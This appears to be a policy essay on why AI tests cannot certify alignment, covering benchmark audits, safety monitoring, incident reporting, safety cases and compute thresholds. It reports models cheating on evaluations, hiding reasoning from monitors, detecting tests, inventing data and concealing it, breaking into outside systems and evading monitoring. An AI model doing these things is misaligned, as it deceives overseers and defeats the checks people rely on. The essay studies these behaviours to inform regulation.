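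OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description did not specify, such as the name of a function, and so rejected working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.

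The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The real share of flawed problems may be larger, because the engineers did not audit the problems that o3 solved consistently. Any problems whose tests accept bad fixes would probably be among those.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew which later version of the software had introduced it. Because memorised answers raised scores that strict marking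 had lowered, the results were no longer a reliable lower bound on the models' ability.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated check flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision confirmed 200 of these, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

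If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, about 512 are sound. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 75 came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the details that the tests required. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

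Mathematics tests can contain many errors, even though definite answers should make them easier to mark. FrontierMath is a set of original problems, most of them unpublished, that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

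Correcting errors in the FrontierMath benchmark raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's announcement. A flawed benchmark can still show which of two models is better. A law with a fixed pass mark is more vulnerable to such errors, because correcting them could change whether a model passes.

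### Three scores for one model

METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a task an AI model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

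| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given, because the estimate is far beyond the test's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The third estimate shows a different weakness. A set of tasks can measure ability only up to about the length of its longest ones, and once a model passes most of those, the estimate depends on extrapolation.

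If a law imposed duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but not under the other two. The standard method is the most sensible for measuring software skill, since a model that cheats has not done the work. But a model that breaks into the marking system has shown an ability that a law on hacking would be meant to cover. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so testers could change the estimate without changing the model. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

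### Whether testers get the same result twice

National institutes that test AI have run three joint exercises, partly to find out how much results depend on the tester. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, which American, British and Singaporean institutes led. The second exercise, described in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Seah and colleagues report on the third, which tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States, which had helped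 lead the pilot.

In the part on hacking, testers ran two unnamed models on two benchmarks, Intercode and the harder Cybench, and varied the conditions. With the original instructions, one model solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks. Two alternative prompts meant to encourage step-by-step reasoning lowered its score to 62.0% and 62.8%. If a law had applied to models scoring above 65%, the choice of prompt would have decided whether it covered this one. The second model scored 56.5% with the original instructions and as low as 50.8% with an alternative. The first model stayed ahead under every prompt, so the ranking was again more stable than the scores.

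The models also responded differently to temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. One did best at 0.85 to 1.0 and the other at 0.55, the lowest value tested. Repeating the tests reduced the uncertainty in success rates over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off.

Some tasks may have looked hard because the test environment lacked what the agent needed. An AI system that scanned the Intercode transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but in very few easy ones. In about half of the runs, agents tried to read files that were missing, damaged or of the wrong type. The exercise also ruled out a small text allowance as a cause of failure. One model had used up its allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the allowance made almost no difference.

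The other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, depended more on judgement. Testers simulated actions such as sending money, which kept the tests harmless but made them less realistic. Human annotators and two AI models decided whether each agent had behaved safely. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the intent behind a task may be inherently subjective.

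If regulators had a technical standard for testing, it could make results easier to repeat by fixing the prompt, tools and temperature. But the two models did best at different temperatures, so any single temperature would understate the ability of at least one of them. The standard could instead require testers to try a range of settings and report the best score, which would give a better lower bound on a model's ability but take more testing.

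### From the test to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than a hundred experts, concludes that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave afterwards, a problem it calls the evaluation gap. In one study it cites, models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a regulator relying on the benchmarks would have missed the change. In another study, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting.

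Testers cannot foresee every use. For example, researchers have bypassed safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that testers cannot predict the size of the difference from one format alone. If a law let developers choose the format, they could pick the one that made their model look safest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what those agents do reliably in real work.

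AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a way to make tests more like real use. Developers take anonymised conversations with earlier models, cut each one off before a reply, have the new model write that reply, and check the results for problems. This tests the model in situations that evaluators might not have thought of. The method is harder to apply to agents, because testers have to reconstruct the files, websites and accounts that an agent would have been working with. Past conversations also cannot include uses that only the new model makes possible, which are often the ones that worry lawmakers. Developers hold most of the logs, so outside testers would need access to them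 or better public collections of conversations.

Governments disagree about how to regulate AI, but there is an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the AI evaluation gap must be closed promptly, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

### From a score to a harm

Lawmakers can learn little about harm from a test score alone, even a valid and repeatable one. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured only part of the chance of success, because it supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

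The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped novices finish the whole sequence, so after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to combine the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that access to LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

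The result for one task also depended on which participants the researchers counted. Among all participants, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group successfully grew human cells, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues had planned both analyses, so they did not pick the second group just to get a positive result. But a law that relied on such a test would have to specify in advance which participants count.

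Neither benchmark scores nor expert opinion predicted the outcome well. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models because they scored well on biology benchmarks. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to finish the core sequence, roughly two and five times the actual shares. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. A law that set a limit on models' scores on a written biology test would depend on a link between score and harm that this trial did not find.

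### Decisions based on imperfect tests

Defenders of current tests can point to useful decisions that people have already made with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a capability threshold. The developers added safeguards as a precaution. METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

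The audits partly support this defence, because testers found the errors and corrected or abandoned the benchmarks. OpenAI adds that AI agents can now inspect tasks at a depth and scale that used to be impractical. But SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI announced its flaws. A law that adopted the benchmark in 2024 would have relied on the flawed tasks until then, and legislatures usually respond more slowly than companies.

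Developers' voluntary decisions to add safeguards are also weak evidence that the same tests could support binding rules, because nobody had to prove anything to an unwilling company. METR got some of its other evidence from OpenAI, which had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

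A precautionary law of the kind described earlier could rely on imperfect tests, because it does not wait for proof of danger. It would also give developers a reason to fund better ones. When a regulator must prove that a model gives dangerous help, the developer has no reason to pay for a trial larger than the biology one. Under a precautionary law, the developer must show that the help stays below a limit. An inconclusive result then obliges it to add safeguards, so a better trial becomes worth paying for. The shortage of good tests is therefore partly a result of political choices, since most developers have had little legal reason to fund them.

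Shifting the burden of proof would help less with misbehaviour that a model conceals. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR says that no traditional pre-release test can settle whether they had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

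## Regulating what can be measured when alignment cannot be certified

A law could forbid companies to release an AI system unless it is aligned. To enforce it, a regulator would need a test that badly aligned models fail and well aligned ones pass, and nobody has such a test. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it confines its models during research.

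The obvious alternative is a long run of trials in which the model does nothing wrong. Such trials prove less than their number suggests.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that testers see no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining value of p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

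| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures this would mean in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. Three thousand failures may be acceptable if they are rude replies, but even one may be too many if it is a break-in to someone else's computer, and testers cannot realistically run an hours-long task 30 million times.

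Real tests rarely meet the conditions of this calculation. A tester who runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 trials, but if failures depend on the scenario, the evidence is closer to that from 100 trials, and the bound is about 3%. If the marking system catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten, only 1,000 of the 10,000 trials can reveal the misbehavior.

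A model can pass every trial and still fail in situations that the tests leave out. If one use in 1,000 involves such a situation, and the model fails in a tenth of those, 10 million uses will produce about 1,000 failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring limited use.

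Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, which summarises an OpenAI article on measuring alignment, reports that models that did more "metagaming" (reasoning about how they are being judged) obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A regulator therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that models always behave better in tests than in real use.

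### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI system, can search this text for signs of cheating. If a model writes that it will hide a mistake and then hides it, the developer has direct evidence that it did so deliberately, which counting outcomes could not provide.

Signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning are much stronger evidence than their absence, because a model can leave out what matters. If training penalises incriminating reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down while continuing the behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends that developers hide the reasoning from automated graders. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that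 models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity. OpenAI already uses a simple form of it, in which classifiers check this activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Goodfire, an interpretability company, agreed in November to study the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Interpretability tools can find patterns that resemble known bad behaviour. Researchers can test the tools by planting a hidden aim in a model, but they cannot be sure that an aim that arose by itself in training would look the same. In 2026, these tools could help expose a misaligned model but could not establish that a model was aligned.

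### Five substitutes

Lawmakers can instead regulate measurable things they believe are linked to risk. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified technical rule needs a separate analysis to show that it addresses the risk.

| Subject of the rule | What an inspector measures | Assumed link to risk | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Computing power used, or how well the trained model predicts text | Danger grows with the scale or quality of training | Later training adds abilities that the measure misses |
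| Dangerous capabilities | Success on tasks such as hacking | A model that lacks an ability cannot misuse it | Users draw out abilities that testers missed |
| Safeguards and security | Share of test attacks that the safeguards stop | Real attacks resemble the test attacks | A model or an intruder finds another route |
| Incidents | Reported cases of misbehaviour | Developers notice failures and report them | Failures stay unnoticed or undisclosed |
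| Safety cases | The argument and evidence that a system is safe enough | A convincing argument means a safe system | A key assumption is false |

### Training inputs

Compute thresholds already decide which models some laws cover. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and the framework takes its scope from those laws, which both rely partly on training compute. Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger when better methods produce the same ability with less compute.

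In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a perplexity score that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

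Perplexity reflects gains from better methods as well as from more chips, but it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to reason and use tools. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have missed most of the progress in between.

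Pachocki concedes this weakness, and also that developers use different data and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Microsoft's AI chief also says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For a lawmaker, the bigger problem is that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown abilities, and companies could fairly ask why it was not 0.72.

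### Dangerous capabilities

Capability thresholds rest on the argument that if a model cannot do something, nobody has to trust it not to do it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared include tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, and conditions for halting development if protections are inadequate.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, including that the risk is measurable. Biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and self-improvement qualified. Sandbagging and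 undermining safeguards did not qualify and became research topics. This omission is awkward because a model that could do both could also hide the abilities OpenAI does track.

GPT-6 Astra tested the upper level. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, the company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Two days later the company began releasing the model, with its full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. The threshold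 triggered protections but was never meant to be a ban.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi's commentary on the framework's first version, argues that developers should set thresholds with a margin because a capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to act on a threshold when the measurement is unclear. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to capability levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group, the company also promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge.

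Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. The second was that governments had moved slowly and shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. A RAND report, for example, had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

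Companies have an interest in blaming immature science when they weaken a promise, and only one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so concerns measurement. Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its own models in May 2025 as a precaution, at what it calls reasonable cost. But the uncertainty weakened its case for asking competitors and governments to do the same. Better tests would have strengthened that case, but they would not have changed the political climate or made even stricter safeguards affordable.

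Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on, and adds risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The policy lists four more revisions by 8 July. A company can learn quickly this way, but a regulator could not enforce a standard that the regulated party rewrites every few weeks.

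### Safeguards and security

Safeguards are easier to test than alignment because testers can know the right answer. They can plant 100 forbidden actions in a model's records, just as organisers of chemical proficiency tests prepare samples with known contents, and count how many a monitor flags. If the monitor catches all 100, the 3/n bound puts its miss rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, at least for violations like the planted ones.

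OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after its models got around limits on internet access during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives figures that a regulator could check. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

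OpenAI combines monitoring with sandboxes (sealed computing environments), isolation from the internet and alignment training, so that one layer can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. But if one attack in 100 exploits a weakness that all three share, the combined miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

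The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, discovered new flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A rule on safeguards should therefore require outsiders to attack them repeatedly, since a certificate from one inspection would soon be out of date.

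### Incident reports

Incident reports record misbehaviour that has occurred, including kinds that no tester thought to look for. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports, all from training or evaluation, and promised to publish more. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. An incident need not cause harm or be part of a pattern to be reported under OpenAI's new framework.

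OpenAI acknowledges that the reports cannot show how common such behaviour is. They do not give the number of runs, and six incidents would be alarming in 10,000 runs but might be reassuring in 10 billion. The count also rises when a company monitors its models more closely. A developer that doubled its monitoring could appear twice as dangerous as a careless rival, so a law that punished high counts would discourage monitoring.

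Companies can also keep incidents to themselves. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI answered that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other cases only after third parties made them public. A legal duty to report, with a clear definition of an incident and protection for employees who speak up, would reduce this problem without new measurement tools, but failures that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

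### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. It has only recently been applied to advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. This approach puts the burden of proof on developers and lets them combine every kind of evidence discussed so far.

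OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safer training treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star". They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, and not the use of the finished model. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, setting levels of test awareness that block further progress, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. It admits that it is difficult to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Evidence about one AI model may not hold for the next, whereas aircraft engineers can often reuse evidence about a known alloy.

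By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. It also let four outside organisations study its systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that it will assess:

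- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If monitors would miss the reasoning behind subversion, a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence that none occurred. Breaking the argument into claims makes this dependence visible, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a single score, but it doesn't strengthen the weakest claim. If a conclusion needed all four claims, and an assessor were 90% sure of each, independently of the others, the assessor should be only 66% sure of the conclusion.

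Apollo's conditions also limit what outsiders will learn. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

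### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about which actions it had taken. She said it had also done worse at staying within its permissions, because it pressed ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

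A test can justify stopping a release even if it cannot justify approving one. OpenAI needed only enough bad results to show that the new model was worse, whereas approval would have required evidence about every situation the model might meet. Comparing two models also takes far fewer runs than certifying one. By the usual formula, testers would need about 2,300 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deception from 1% to 2% of tasks. To show that deception happened less than once in 10 million uses, they would need 30 million runs without any deception.

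A regulator could turn this into a rule that no new model may score worse than its predecessor on agreed tests of honesty and obedience. The rule would allow any faults the predecessor had, and repeated attempts would weaken it. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model again and use it for later products. If a flawed candidate has a 20% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of five such candidates passes is 67%. Developers could reduce this risk by withholding some tests from the people who train the models, and regulators could require a record of every failed candidate.

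The decision is weaker evidence of what companies would accept under a binding rule. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company gave up relatively little by skipping one update.

### Whether capability rules are enough for now

The best argument for capability rules is that they do not require anyone to solve alignment first. A regulator can leave weak models alone and concentrate on the few that might enable severe harm. Anthropic says its capability thresholds pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, add a reason to limit capability even if alignment succeeds, since a perfectly aligned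 system far beyond human understanding might still be beyond human control.

Critics can reply that these rules work best for models that stay below the thresholds, and the leading models no longer do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is revising its framework as its models approach or cross levels that date largely from 2023. A model above a threshold has the dangerous ability, so safety depends on safeguards and on how the model behaves. A rule that requires only safeguards therefore permits a system whose alignment nobody has established.

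The two Astra models illustrate the objection. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards although it was Critical in cybersecurity, and withheld its successor because of deception and unauthorised actions. A rule based only on hacking ability would presumably have treated the two alike. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, exposed a different gap. The framework's requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply to the models that carried out the attack, because Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level and OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

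Capability rules are therefore a reasonable basis for regulating models that fall well short of dangerous abilities, provided that testers try hard to elicit those abilities. For models above the thresholds, a law would also have to set conditions on behaviour and oversight. It could require outside testers to attack the safeguards, along with comparisons with earlier models, incident reports and a safety case. It could also withhold permission when the evidence was inconclusive.

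Altman and Brockman propose that before passing the first shared threshold, developers should have to show that monitors can reliably detect a model's mistakes and unsafe actions, a property they call "monitorability." Testers can partly measure this by planting violations and seeing whether monitors catch them, so it is a more practical condition than proof of alignment. But *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki's plan does not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

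## Counting computing power and finding chips

Lawmakers who want a number that an inspector can check have mostly chosen training compute, which is easy to estimate in advance and depends on physical chips that need a lot of power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without learning how a model works, and that a high threshold spares small developers because heavy computing is expensive.

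Few companies make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip, whereas nobody could record every new batch of a microbe.

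### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of top speed they reached. For example, a developer might train a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second (1 followed by 15 zeros), about the top speed of Nvidia's H100. At full speed they would do 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the model at 35% utilisation, when the total is 1.4 × 10²⁶, but not at 25%, when it is 0.97 × 10²⁶.

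Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates could therefore estimate this run's total computation at anywhere from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The architecture method needs no information about chips. Running a model on one token takes about two operations for each of its parameters, or weights, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

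The European Commission (2025) accepts either method under the EU's AI Act, as long as the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. If the threshold is 10²⁵ and a company reports 0.8 × 10²⁵, its true figure could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and the report would still meet the standard. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the threshold to the top of the error margin, so that any estimate above about 0.77 × 10²⁵ would count as over the threshold.

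Deliberate understatement of compute is harder to deal with. Erben and colleagues want companies to report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the researchers would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A company could also adjust both figures to match. Electricity use and cloud companies' billing records would provide a more independent check, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as the cloud business that would supply the records. A regulator could also investigate any model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest.

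### What belongs in the count

Both formulas work best for pretraining, which uses a fixed body of text, but developers now do much more than pretraining. The European Commission's general rule is that companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which leaves many cases open to dispute.

Reinforcement learning is one of them, because the model first has to produce the attempts it learns from. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, each token used for training requires 26 operations per parameter (20 to produce the ten attempts and 6 to learn from one). A company that applied the architecture formula only to the tokens it trained on would miss 77% of the computation.

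Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, raises the same problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computing power used to generate all 100. An outsider who sees only the 10 samples cannot tell how many the developer discarded. The developer need not count the computing power behind publicly available synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out of the count, since developers can reuse it in many models, but they acknowledge that the AI Act's introductory text includes it.

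In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The developer may leave the compute that trained the larger model out of the figure it declares for the small one. A company could therefore train a large model with 10²⁶ operations, keep it in-house and release a small imitation with a declared figure of 10²⁴, although much of the small model's ability came from the large one.

The compute count for a system made of several models can differ tenfold depending on the counting rule. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each of which took 10²⁵ operations, into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the compute used for all ten, which gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10²⁵, because joining models rarely creates new abilities. They admit that a developer could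 use their rule to hide compute.

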